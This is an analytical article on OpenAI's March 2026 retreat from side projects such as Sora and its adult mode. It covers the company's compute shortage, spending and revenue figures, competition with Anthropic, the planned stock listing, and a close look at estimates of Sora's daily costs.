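# OpenAI's March 2026 retreat from side projects and its planned stock listing

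## OpenAI's products, money and computing power before March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told its staff to concentrate on coding tools and business customers and to drop what one executive called "side quests", a video-game term for optional missions. By the end of the month the company had announced that it would discontinue its video generator Sora (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026) and had put an erotic version of ChatGPT on hold indefinitely (Inquirer, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). Around the same time it dropped the checkout that let people buy goods inside ChatGPT.

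OpenAI's focus on business customers was partly a return to its original market. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* traces the company's first commercial product to 2020, when it released an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Its first coding tool, Codex, followed in 2021. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made a supplier to developers into a household name. Three years later, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by OpenAI's count.

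Sam Altman was chief executive throughout early 2026. Fidji Simo ran the products as chief executive of applications, a title the company changed in March to chief executive of "AGI deployment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Mark Chen was chief research officer, Greg Brockman president and Sarah Friar chief financial officer. Axios, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that in March Altman handed oversight of safety to Chen and of security to Brockman so that he could spend his time raising capital and securing data centres.

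### What the company launched and announced

Between May 2025 and January 2026 OpenAI added seven ventures to the chatbot and the developer business:

- On 21 May 2025 Altman and Ive (2025), in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, announced that the team of io, a hardware start-up founded by the former Apple design chief Jony Ive, would join OpenAI to develop devices. Fortune (2025) put the price at $6.5 billion.
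- On 29 September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, with which Americans could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. Merchants paid a small fee on each sale, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025).
- On 30 September 2025 it released the Sora app, a social network for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, which its makers presented in OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).
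- In October 2025 Altman promised an "adult mode": ChatGPT would soon write erotica for users who had proved their age, as Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reported.
- On 21 October 2025 came Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, at first for Apple's Mac computers only (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) promised Windows and phone versions later).
- On 7 January 2026 the company opened a waiting list for ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the chatbot to which users can connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week as over 230 million.
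- On 16 January 2026 Simo set out a plan for advertising in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), with tests in the United States to begin within weeks.

Rumage (2026), in *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*, also counts a robotics programme that the company restarted in January 2025 and a jobs platform that it announced that September. Shopping, Sora and Atlas all reached the public within about three weeks that autumn. Sora and Atlas already had users to serve, while staff were still working on the promised adult mode and device.

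### How OpenAI earns money, and why free users cost it money

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing (Associated Press, 2025). In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) described three established sources of income: subscriptions for individuals, workplace plans that combine a subscription with charges for use, and the API, which developers and companies pay for according to how much they use it. Fees from shopping and advertising were newer.

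With most older software, one more user costs the maker almost nothing, because the program already exists and often runs on the user's own machine. A chatbot has to compute every answer afresh on expensive chips in a data centre, so even free users cost OpenAI money. Friar put the cost in cents per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A single reply therefore cost very little, but hundreds of millions of people were asking for replies every week, and those on the free plan brought in nothing unless advertisers paid. Simo's plan was to show ads on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan so that more people could use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits", which means that OpenAI was already rationing free use.

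OpenAI also offered Sora for free at first, with generous limits that were "still subject to compute constraints". The company's only plan for making money from it was to let users pay for an extra video when demand exceeded the available computing power.

OpenAI's 2025 sales have been reported as both $20 billion and $13.1 billion. The first figure is annualized revenue, which is recent sales, often those of a single month, scaled up to a full year. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported Friar's statement that this measure had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier. The second figure, which Futurism took from CNBC's sources, is what customers actually paid over the twelve months. The two can both be right, because annualized revenue is higher than the year's actual sales when a company is growing fast. An annualized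 $20 billion means sales of about $1.7 billion in the latest month, and a company that more than tripled its sales in a year took in far less than that at the start of the year.

By either measure, OpenAI spent more than it earned. It burned $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to CNBC's sources. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027 and did not expect a profit until 2030.

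### Compute

"Compute" is the industry's term for the chips, data centres and other equipment behind AI models. Goldman Sachs defined it that way when reporting Friar's remark to a London audience that "We all need more compute". OpenAI needs compute for training and inference. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and it occupies a very large number of chips before the model brings in any revenue. Inference means running a finished model to answer users, and it uses a little compute for every request, for as long as the product exists.

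Both jobs use the same limited supply of chips. OpenAI can't expand that supply at short notice because, as Friar wrote, securing the best capacity takes commitments made years in advance. A chip that is rendering a video can't also be writing code for a paying customer or training the next model. People inside the company complained about this trade-off in the case of Sora. Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of the matter, who said the app's heavy use of computing power had left other teams with less.

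Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, so the chips freed by closing a product are not necessarily the ones a training run needs. Products also differ in how much compute they use. With Instant Checkout, the merchant's own systems handled the order, payment and delivery, so the checkout step itself can hardly have used much of OpenAI's compute, though it did take people's time.

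How scarce was compute? Friar called it "the scarcest resource in AI" and gave figures to show that sales follow it. The unit is the gigawatt, a measure of the electrical power that the data centres can draw:

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion |

That is close to $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt in each year. Friar concluded that more compute would have brought customers and income faster, but three data points on two rising lines don't establish that. Revenue also affects compute, since by Friar's own account it pays for the next round. And a finance chief raising money for data centres has reason to favour the view that they produce sales. Axios also reported a shortage, describing all the leading AI companies as short of processing power for both research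 and commercial work.

### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

To address its shortage of computing power, OpenAI had signed up to as much as $1.4 trillion in deals with cloud and chip companies by November 2025, according to Fortune. This included almost $100 billion for backup capacity to meet demand from products that did not exist yet. On 20 February 2026, Ghaffary reported that the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Futurism called this a "massive downshift" to well under half of the original commitment.

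The two numbers cover different periods. Fortune spread the $1.4 trillion over eight years from late 2025, and Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, likewise gave 2033 as the end date. The $600 billion stops three years earlier. To compare them one needs to know how much of the larger sum was due by 2030, and OpenAI has not published a schedule. The venture investor Tunguz built one from the contracts with seven suppliers, which by his count came to $1.15 trillion through 2035:

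| Year | Estimated spending | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2026 | $14 billion | $20 billion |
| 2027 | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion | $182 billion |
| 2029 | $173 billion | $355 billion |
| 2030 | $295 billion | $650 billion |

On this estimate, the old commitments already implied about $650 billion by the end of 2030, so the cut to $600 billion is small. The exact figure is unreliable because Tunguz had to assume how the payments are spread across the years, and his total is smaller than the company's. Scaling his schedule up to $1.4 trillion gives about $790 billion by the end of 2030, which would make $600 billion a cut of roughly a quarter. The $1.4 trillion was also never a fixed obligation. Friar wrote that OpenAI builds flexibility into its contracts and commits capital in tranches as demand appears. The evidence supports at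 most a modest cut, and the apparent halving comes mainly from the shorter period.

In Tunguz's schedule, more than two-thirds of the money through 2030 falls in 2029 and 2030. A change to those years would have little effect on the number of chips OpenAI had in the spring of 2026, so the revised plan can't by itself explain why teams were competing for them.

OpenAI paired the new spending figure with a forecast of more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030, about fourteen times its annualized revenue for 2025. Nolan cited a less optimistic forecast from the bank HSBC, which projected revenue of up to $213 billion by 2030 and a gap of $207 billion between what OpenAI would generate and what it would need. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, wrote that ChatGPT had reportedly missed an internal target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

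### What a stock listing involves

A company can raise such sums through an initial public offering, or IPO, its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. In the United States, it must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The S-1 describes the company's business, accounts and risks. A company may start with a confidential S-1, a draft that the regulator reviews and comments on privately, but it must publish the document before it can sell the shares.

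At the end of January 2026, Nolan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had begun informal talks with banks and might bring its listing forward to late that year. Nolan pointed out that a public OpenAI would have to disclose far more about its finances and cash burn, and that shareholders would expect results every quarter. As a private company, OpenAI did not have to publish this information, so many of the figures in the press come from anonymous sources or the company's own announcements. Reporters were already linking its products to a possible listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the advertising plan as part of a wider effort to diversify revenue before a possible IPO.

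### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI's leaders had tried to narrow the company's work before March 2026. On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo to employees, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier, with strong test results, and Gemini's audience had grown to 650 million monthly users (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users.

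The memo moved staff and attention to the chatbot's personalization, speed, reliability and the range of questions it could answer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. The Associated Press listed the delayed work as advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, such as finding a product and ordering it. People familiar with the memo confirmed its main points to Bloomberg for *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), and one recalled that Altman had called for a "surge".

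A week later, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called the alert "a way of forcing company focus" and said it was rather refreshing at a company "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*).

The focus did not last long. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health 37 days after the memo and its advertising plan after 46 days, and by 20 February it was testing ads on some users. Tech Brew observed that launches seemed to have continued at much the same pace. Altman had postponed projects in December but cancelled none, so each team could bring its product back a few weeks later.

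The December effort also differed from the one in March in its aim, which was to defend the consumer chatbot against Google. But in the same appearance, Lightcap acknowledged that OpenAI sold businesses ChatGPT for office staff and an API for developers, with little in between, such as coding assistants that employees can direct and that work inside their company's own code. Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models, already had coding tools that were popular with software engineers.

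## The March staff meeting and the decision to drop "side quests"

Fidji Simo set out OpenAI's new priorities at an all-staff meeting in the week before 16 March 2026. The Wall Street Journal, which saw some of the remarks, reported them on 16 March, and The Information published its own account the same night. CNBC followed on 17 March with a story based on a partial transcript.

The Journal's story focused on what had gone wrong. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo told the staff, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. She also said that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. CNBC's transcript had more about the future of ChatGPT. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*, Simo said that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" towards high-productivity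 uses and would turn its customers into high-compute users by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool". CNBC also reported, citing an unnamed source rather than the transcript, that the company could list its shares by the fourth quarter.

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, Arámburo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*. In another version of the story, Arámburo added that Reuters could not verify the Journal's report. The evidence for the exact wording of Simo's remarks therefore comes from the outlets that saw them. The change of direction is better established because Simo confirmed it publicly three days later.

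When the meeting took place, OpenAI had chosen a direction but had not announced which products it would drop. Simo said that Sam Altman and Mark Chen were still looking at which areas to give less priority, and that staff would hear in the coming weeks. Press reports from that week suggest the list was still open. Tech Brew, citing a Journal article of 15 March, described the adult mode as "very much still on" despite technical setbacks and internal controversy. Altman denied rumours that the hardware project would close. Quartz reported a plan to bring Sora's video generation into ChatGPT. Within about two weeks OpenAI had shelved the adult mode and announced the end of Sora. Its leaders either made those decisions after the meeting or had not yet told the staff.

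The Information had reported OpenAI's retreat from shopping about two weeks before the stories on the meeting, so in that case Simo was describing a policy that the company had already begun to carry out. The Information later wrote that Simo had been sceptical of Instant Checkout.

In March Simo asked for the urgency of Altman's December code red without the formal alert. Simo said that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", then added, "I don't think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense." Several outlets reported, not quite accurately, that Simo had put the company on a new "code red". The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) left out the first half of the second quotation, which made Simo appear to favour declaring codes.

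### Why a company short of chips wanted heavier users

In March Simo wanted ChatGPT to have customers who would each use more computing power, even though OpenAI was already short of it. In a late 2025 interview with WIRED, quoted in Parekh's *AI: A Close-up of OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'*, Simo had spoken of "how constrained we are internally" and of how much more the company could do with more GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

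The plan makes sense given that more than nine in ten people using ChatGPT weren't paying for it. When OpenAI announced new funding on 27 February, it reported more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million business users.

Suppose a group of chips can either answer 1,000 short questions from people on the free plan or run one long coding job for a company that pays $10. The company uses a thousand times as much compute as any of the free users, but apart from advertising, it is the only source of revenue. If chips are the bottleneck, OpenAI should care much more about how much it earns from each hour of chip time than about how much each customer uses. In a June 2026 podcast interview summarized by Shortform (2026), Sarah Friar said that API customers bring in more revenue per token, but that OpenAI wanted to serve all users anyway.

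Heavy use helps OpenAI only if the customer pays for it. Someone on a fixed monthly fee who starts running long tasks costs OpenAI more but pays no more. The strategy therefore works best with customers whom OpenAI charges by use, as it does on the API and partly on workplace plans, and with people who move up to a more expensive subscription when they reach their limits.

Agents made such heavy use realistic. A person can only type so many questions in a day, but can direct several agents at once, each working for hours. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, noted in March that a software engineer could now use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a month. That is an extreme case, but an engineer spending $100,000 a month would bring in as much revenue as 5,000 people paying $20 each.

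Analysts told Tech Brew that business customers were also preferable because their spending is larger and easier to predict. Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum Group expected ChatGPT's consumer features to become a "funnel to enterprise", introducing people to a product that their employers would then buy. Greg Brockman rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving from consumers to businesses. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he named two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its user. The assistant is at least as much a consumer product as a business one. Simo's phrase "productivity in general" is consistent with either a move toward businesses or Brockman's account.

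### Anthropic's gains and the 40% figure

Simo told the staff that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI had to win back its lead among software developers and business customers. Anthropic had two products for that market, Claude Code for programmers and Cowork for other office work. PYMNTS linked the popularity of such tools to an early February fall in the shares of business-software companies that erased more than $800 billion of market value. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026) put Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion and that of OpenAI's Codex at just over $1 billion.

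The same article gave Anthropic 40% of "the enterprise AI market" and OpenAI 27%, without naming a source. The figures match those in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report marks Anthropic with an asterisk because Menlo is an investor in the company.

Menlo and an independent research firm surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies between 7 and 25 November 2025. The respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each AI developer's models. Menlo estimated spending on model APIs from these answers, giving more weight to larger applications and checking the results against published financial figures where it could.

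That is much narrower than "the enterprise AI market". Tully and colleagues estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $12.5 billion, about a third, on model APIs. They counted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, in a different category, so the 27% excludes one of OpenAI's main business products. The survey was also four months old by Simo's meeting.

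Tech Newsday wrote that OpenAI's share had "declined to 27 per cent". Menlo's earlier edition, whose results National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) carried in July, makes the timing clearer:

| Share of business API market (Menlo) | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
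| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |

OpenAI lost its lead before the middle of 2025. It launched the Sora app, Instant Checkout and Atlas that autumn, after its share in Menlo's figures had already halved and roughly stabilized. The two-point rise in its share means little in a survey of this size, but the figures show no sign that OpenAI lost business customers because of the autumn launches. Anthropic's gain in the second half of the year came mostly from smaller suppliers.

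Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, offers a check on the investor's survey. It counts how many of the businesses that pay through its system are buying each company's AI. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that 24.4% of them paid for Anthropic in February 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier. OpenAI still had the most customers, but its share had just fallen by 1.5 points, the largest monthly drop Ramp had recorded for any AI model company. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of direct contests with OpenAI. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) put OpenAI ahead by 35.2% to 30.6% at the end of March, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic took the lead in April.

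Menlo and Ramp disagreed in March about which company was ahead because Menlo estimated spending while Ramp counted customers. In Ramp's index, a firm with a handful of ChatGPT subscriptions counts as much as one that runs its whole software department on Claude. OpenAI dismissed Ramp's sample as too small, comparing it to judging "the global lemon market" from a child's lemonade stand. Evans, who relayed the remark, had also wondered about the sample. Ramp's customers may well be unusual, but the shift to Anthropic among them was very large, and Menlo found a shift in the same direction using a different method. Simo had good reason to worry about Anthropic, even though the 40% figure covers only part of the market.

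It is less certain that the side projects caused the problem. Brockman instead told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had always done well in programming competitions, but the company had put too little work into usability and had not trained them on the messy code that real businesses have. He said it "got very serious" about this around the middle of 2025 and had since caught up. If he is right, the mistake was in OpenAI's coding work, and closing a video app would not have corrected it. Codex was also recovering before the March cuts could have helped. Simo wrote on X that it had passed two million weekly users, roughly four times the number in January. The side projects had not stopped it from growing, though more chips and attention might have made it grow faster.

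### What employees described

Current and former employees also told the Journal that the number of parallel projects caused a lack of focus and that the strategy was sometimes hard to follow. Altman had compared the approach to "betting on a series of startups" inside OpenAI. Unlike most startups, though, OpenAI's teams had to share a budget. Managers often moved compute between teams at short notice, according to The Decoder's account of the Journal's reporting.

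Employees also complained about how OpenAI had organized the work. The Sora team belonged to the research department, although it made one of the company's most prominent consumer products. In 2025, OpenAI launched an agent mode that could use a web browser for the user. It reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for.

These accounts are anonymous, and former employees may not judge a company fairly. But the accounts fit with a note Simo wrote to staff about the planned "superapp", a single desktop application to replace several separate ones. Simo wrote that OpenAI had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026). A stack is the set of software layers beneath an application, and a company with several stacks has to build and repair many things more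 than once. Better chips or more money would only partly relieve this duplicated work.

Simo publicly defended the refocus on 19 March, in a reply on X to a post about the superapp. "Companies go through phases of exploration and phases of refocus; both are critical," Simo wrote (quoted in TechSpot, 2026). Simo added that when new bets start to work, as Codex had, it is "very important to double down on them and avoid distractions".

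At the staff meeting, Simo had presented the refocus as a response to Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. The post did not mention Anthropic and presented the refocus as the natural next step after a successful experiment. Both explanations could be true, since Codex could be growing fast and still be behind Claude Code. But an executive has obvious reasons to stress the competition when trying to hurry the staff and the success when customers and investors are reading.

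The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, with hiring in every function. That plan fits better with a company dropping side projects because it was short of compute, and perhaps of senior managers' time, than with one trying mainly to save on salaries.

Simo soon made an exception to the rule. On 2 April OpenAI announced that it was buying TBPN, a daily technology talk show, whose hosts would also advise the company on marketing and communications. The Information reported that some employees thought the news was a late April Fools' joke. Simo went on medical leave on 3 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), and gave up the product role in July (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*). She was therefore absent for much of the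 time that OpenAI was carrying out the refocus she had announced.

### Were the side projects a search for something better?

Evans doubted that the refocus would solve OpenAI's underlying problem, arguing in the newsletter of 22 March that nobody yet knew what the company's competitive advantage could be. The side projects, in Evans's view, had been experiments meant to find "something more durable than a commodity model". A commodity is a product that buyers can get from several suppliers and choose mainly on price. If OpenAI's models are commodities, dropping the experiments leaves the company with the kind of product it was trying to move beyond.

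Evans had already set out the reasoning in *How will OpenAI compete?*. About half a dozen organisations make leading models of roughly equal ability, and they overtake one another every few weeks. OpenAI has far more users than most, but ChatGPT, unlike a social network, doesn't become more useful to each person as others join. By OpenAI's own figures, 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans concluded that people who use a chatbot so little will not notice small differences between models, so competition will depend on brand and distribution, where Google and Meta are strong.

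Evans's claim that 80% of users came "a couple of times a week at most" goes further than the data, since fewer than 1,000 messages a year is also consistent with opening ChatGPT every day and asking two questions. His broader point about light use still holds, and it is a problem for Simo's plan because people need work to hand over before they can become high-compute users. Evans thought that someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week may not think of something next week just because the model has improved.

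Evans did not admire the side projects and thought some looked like imitations of older technology platforms. But Evans objected that OpenAI needed to find something, and that concentrating on coding and business software means giving up much of the search.

The best available answer is that the search had already turned something up. Ben Thompson argued along these lines in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles*, an essay published on the day of the Journal's report. An agent needs both a model and a "harness", the software that controls the model, gives it tools and checks its work. People using Codex or Claude Code give instructions to the harness, not directly to the model. A company that develops both can make them fit each other, and a customer can't then switch to a cheaper model and expect the same results. According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, Thompson cited Microsoft as evidence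 because it built Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's Claude rather than on a system that would accept any model.

Ramp's data give this some support. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, considered Codex and Claude Code roughly comparable and noted that Codex was cheaper, yet so many businesses chose Anthropic that it had to ration its service. Buyers of a true commodity would have taken the cheaper product. But Kharazian guessed that businesses preferred Anthropic because it had become "cool", helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense. Being fashionable protects a company from competitors much less than a harness does. The same data also show how fast business customers can change their minds, because OpenAI's adoption had been accelerating fastest in 2025. Thompson may be right that agents are not commodities, but by March 2026 they had not given OpenAI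 a lasting hold on its customers.

Brockman gave Kantrowitz a more practical answer, that OpenAI did not have enough compute even for its two top priorities and so "just can't possibly get to all of" the other things that AI might be good for. Asked whether the company might miss something by betting so heavily on one line of models, Brockman replied, "absolutely, yes." That concedes much of what Evans said, but Evans's objection does not account for the compute shortage. Each further experiment would have taken chips from Codex, the one new product that was clearly gaining users, at a time when Anthropic was winning most first-time buyers. On the evidence of March 2026, putting Codex first was reasonable. So was Evans's doubt about whether it would give OpenAI a durable advantage, which the refocus did not settle.

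### March 2026 in order

- Early March: The Information reports that OpenAI has retreated from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT.
- Early March: OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, a model aimed at coding and agents (MobileSyrup's *OpenAI to refocus on just business, productivity*).
- Week of 9 March: Simo tells the all-hands meeting that OpenAI must stop being distracted by side projects.
- 15 March: The Wall Street Journal reports that work on the adult mode is continuing.
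- 16 March: The Journal and The Information report Simo's remarks.
- 17 March: CNBC reports the partial transcript and a possible stock listing by the fourth quarter.
- 19 March: OpenAI confirms its plan for a superapp, and Simo defends the refocus on X.
- 20 March: MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI is building an "AI research intern", due by September (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT superapp, ‘AI research intern’* (2026)).
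- Week of 23 March: OpenAI announces the end of Sora, while Heath (2026), for *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, is on the way to interview the leaders of Codex.
- Late March: OpenAI puts the adult mode on hold indefinitely.
- During March: OpenAI raises $122 billion, by Friar's later account to staff (Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’*).

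## Sora: why the video app was closed

Sora was the best-known product that OpenAI gave up after Simo's speech. On 24 March 2026 Altman wrote to employees that the company would wind down every product that used its video models, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. The Sora app had been available for less than six months.

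### From research preview to social network

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), published in the Journal on 29 March, tells the story of Sora. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, friends from their doctoral studies at Berkeley, joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world by making video from text. OpenAI showed the first results in February 2024, including videos of woolly mammoths crossing a snowy field and a woman walking down a neon-lit street in Tokyo. It released Sora to the public that December.

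A video model learns how things look and move from a large amount of existing video, then generates new video from a written description. To continue a clip of a bouncing ball convincingly, it must have learned something about how balls bounce. Researchers call this "world simulation", and it was the project's scientific purpose from the start. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it wrote that the first model had shown signs of object permanence, meaning that an object in the video continues to exist when something else hides it. The company thought such systems would be critical for AI that understands the physical world.

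The Sora group worked apart from the researchers who built ChatGPT's language models, and it kept its work so secret that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. In spring 2025, Meta tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers, including Peebles. OpenAI gave Peebles a raise to stay, and soon afterwards he was overseeing the training of a new video model and the creation of a consumer app. The order of events is consistent with OpenAI having expanded Sora to keep him, but Jin and Toonkel don't say that it did.

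OpenAI released the Sora app with its new model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025. The company thought Sora 2 might be to video what GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had been to text. Users typed a description and received a ten-second clip a few minutes later, and they could upload their faces to appear in it. AP (2026) described the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Such a business needs a very large audience that keeps coming back.

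### How many people used it

Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, although new users needed an invitation. Axios reported that it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By Halloween people had downloaded it four million times, according to the analytics firm Appfigures, cited in Forbes (2025).

Sacra's *Why Sora failed* reports that downloads then fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February, and that the app was out of the App Store's top 100 by January. New downloads fell 32% from November to December, a month when most apps do well, according to the Appfigures data in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios, citing TechCrunch, reported a 45% fall by January. If both percentages compare one month with the month before, Sacra's November figure implies about 2.2 million downloads in December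 and 1.2 million in January, which is consistent with its February figure. Users were also spending less money in the app.

Download counts can show that fewer new people are installing an app, but not how many earlier users have left. The Journal therefore also used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website and app use. Similarweb estimated that Sora had roughly a million users worldwide soon after its launch and fewer than 500,000 in later months.

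Jin and Toonkel don't say whether that means users per day, per week or per month. A daily count seems most likely, because Sacra put monthly users at about 5 million, and an app with four million downloads in its first month is very unlikely to have had only a million users that month. None of these numbers includes people who used Sora through other companies' software, and the download figures also leave out the Sora website.

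Even by the highest estimate, Sora's audience was tiny compared with the 900 million people who used ChatGPT every week. Sacra attributes this to people mostly watching AI videos elsewhere. Clips spread on Instagram and TikTok, which had 3 billion and 2 billion monthly users, so OpenAI paid to make videos that kept people on its competitors' apps.

### Did Sora cost $15 million a day or $1 million?

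Press reports give both figures, and they come from different sources at different times. The larger one is an estimate that Forbes published on 10 November 2025, six weeks after the app's launch. OpenAI declined to share usage data or to comment, so Forbes had to build the estimate from outside:

1. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of GPU time, for example ten minutes on four GPUs at once.
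2. Renting a GPU cost just under $2 an hour, so a clip cost about $1.30.
3. Forbes took an estimated 4.5 million users and assumed that a quarter of them posted ten videos a day on average, which makes about 11.3 million clips.
4. At $1.30 each, those clips cost almost $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year.

The cost per clip is the more reliable part of this estimate. An analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, told Forbes that it seemed reasonable. It is also close to what OpenAI charged developers: $1 for a ten-second clip from the standard model and $3 from the better one. Video is expensive because the model must generate about two dozen images for every second and keep them consistent. For the price of one standard clip, a developer could buy about 75,000 words from GPT-5, enough to fill a novel.

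The number of clips is much less reliable. An estimate of 4.5 million users is close to the total number of downloads at the time, so the calculation counts nearly everyone who had installed the app as a user. It then assumes that more than 1.1 million people posted ten videos every day, which is more people than Similarweb found using the app at all. Forbes also made an error in the other direction by leaving out clips that Sora blocked and drafts that users never posted, which also took chip time.

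Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* noted that Peebles had written on 30 October that the "economics are currently completely unsustainable". His statement confirms that OpenAI was losing money on Sora, but not how much.

By March 2026, reports were repeating the estimate without its date. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) said, in the present tense, that OpenAI "spends" $15 million a day on the videos. Reyes (2026) correctly described the figure as a peak but applied it to all of the app's roughly six months, and concluded that OpenAI had spent $1,304 for every dollar it earned. At $1 million a day, the same calculation gives about $87.

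The $1 million figure comes from the Journal's article of 29 March. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly that much every day. Sora earned far too little to turn a cost of $15 million a day into a loss of only $1 million. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) put its lifetime revenue at $1.4 million, and Reyes counted $2.1 million in purchases inside the app. Over the 175 days between launch and the closure announcement, those totals average $8,000 to $12,000 a day. Developer fees may have added to that, but they would have had to be over a thousand times as large to account for the difference.

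The dates explain part of the difference. Forbes made its estimate near the peak, and the Journal's source was presumably describing a later period, although the article doesn't say which. But if the number of users merely halved and nothing else changed, the cost would have fallen only from $15 million to $7.5 million. The bigger difference comes from Forbes's assumption about users. Putting Similarweb's numbers into the same formula gives much lower costs:

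| Users assumed | Clips per day | Cost per day at $1.30 a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million (Forbes) | 11.3 million | about $15 million |
| 1 million (Similarweb, peak) | 2.5 million | about $3.3 million |
| 500,000 (Similarweb, later months) | 1.25 million | about $1.6 million |

The last row is close to the Journal's figure. OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to generate video by then, and the remaining users may have made fewer clips as the novelty wore off. The company may also value an hour of its own chips at less than the market rent. The $1 million figure comes from one anonymous source, but it is the better estimate of what Sora was costing when OpenAI closed it.

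A loss of $1 million a day is $365 million a year, less than 5% of the $8 billion in cash that OpenAI burned in 2025. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the month it closed Sora, so it could have afforded the loss, and the loss alone is a weak explanation for the closure.

### The chips and Spud

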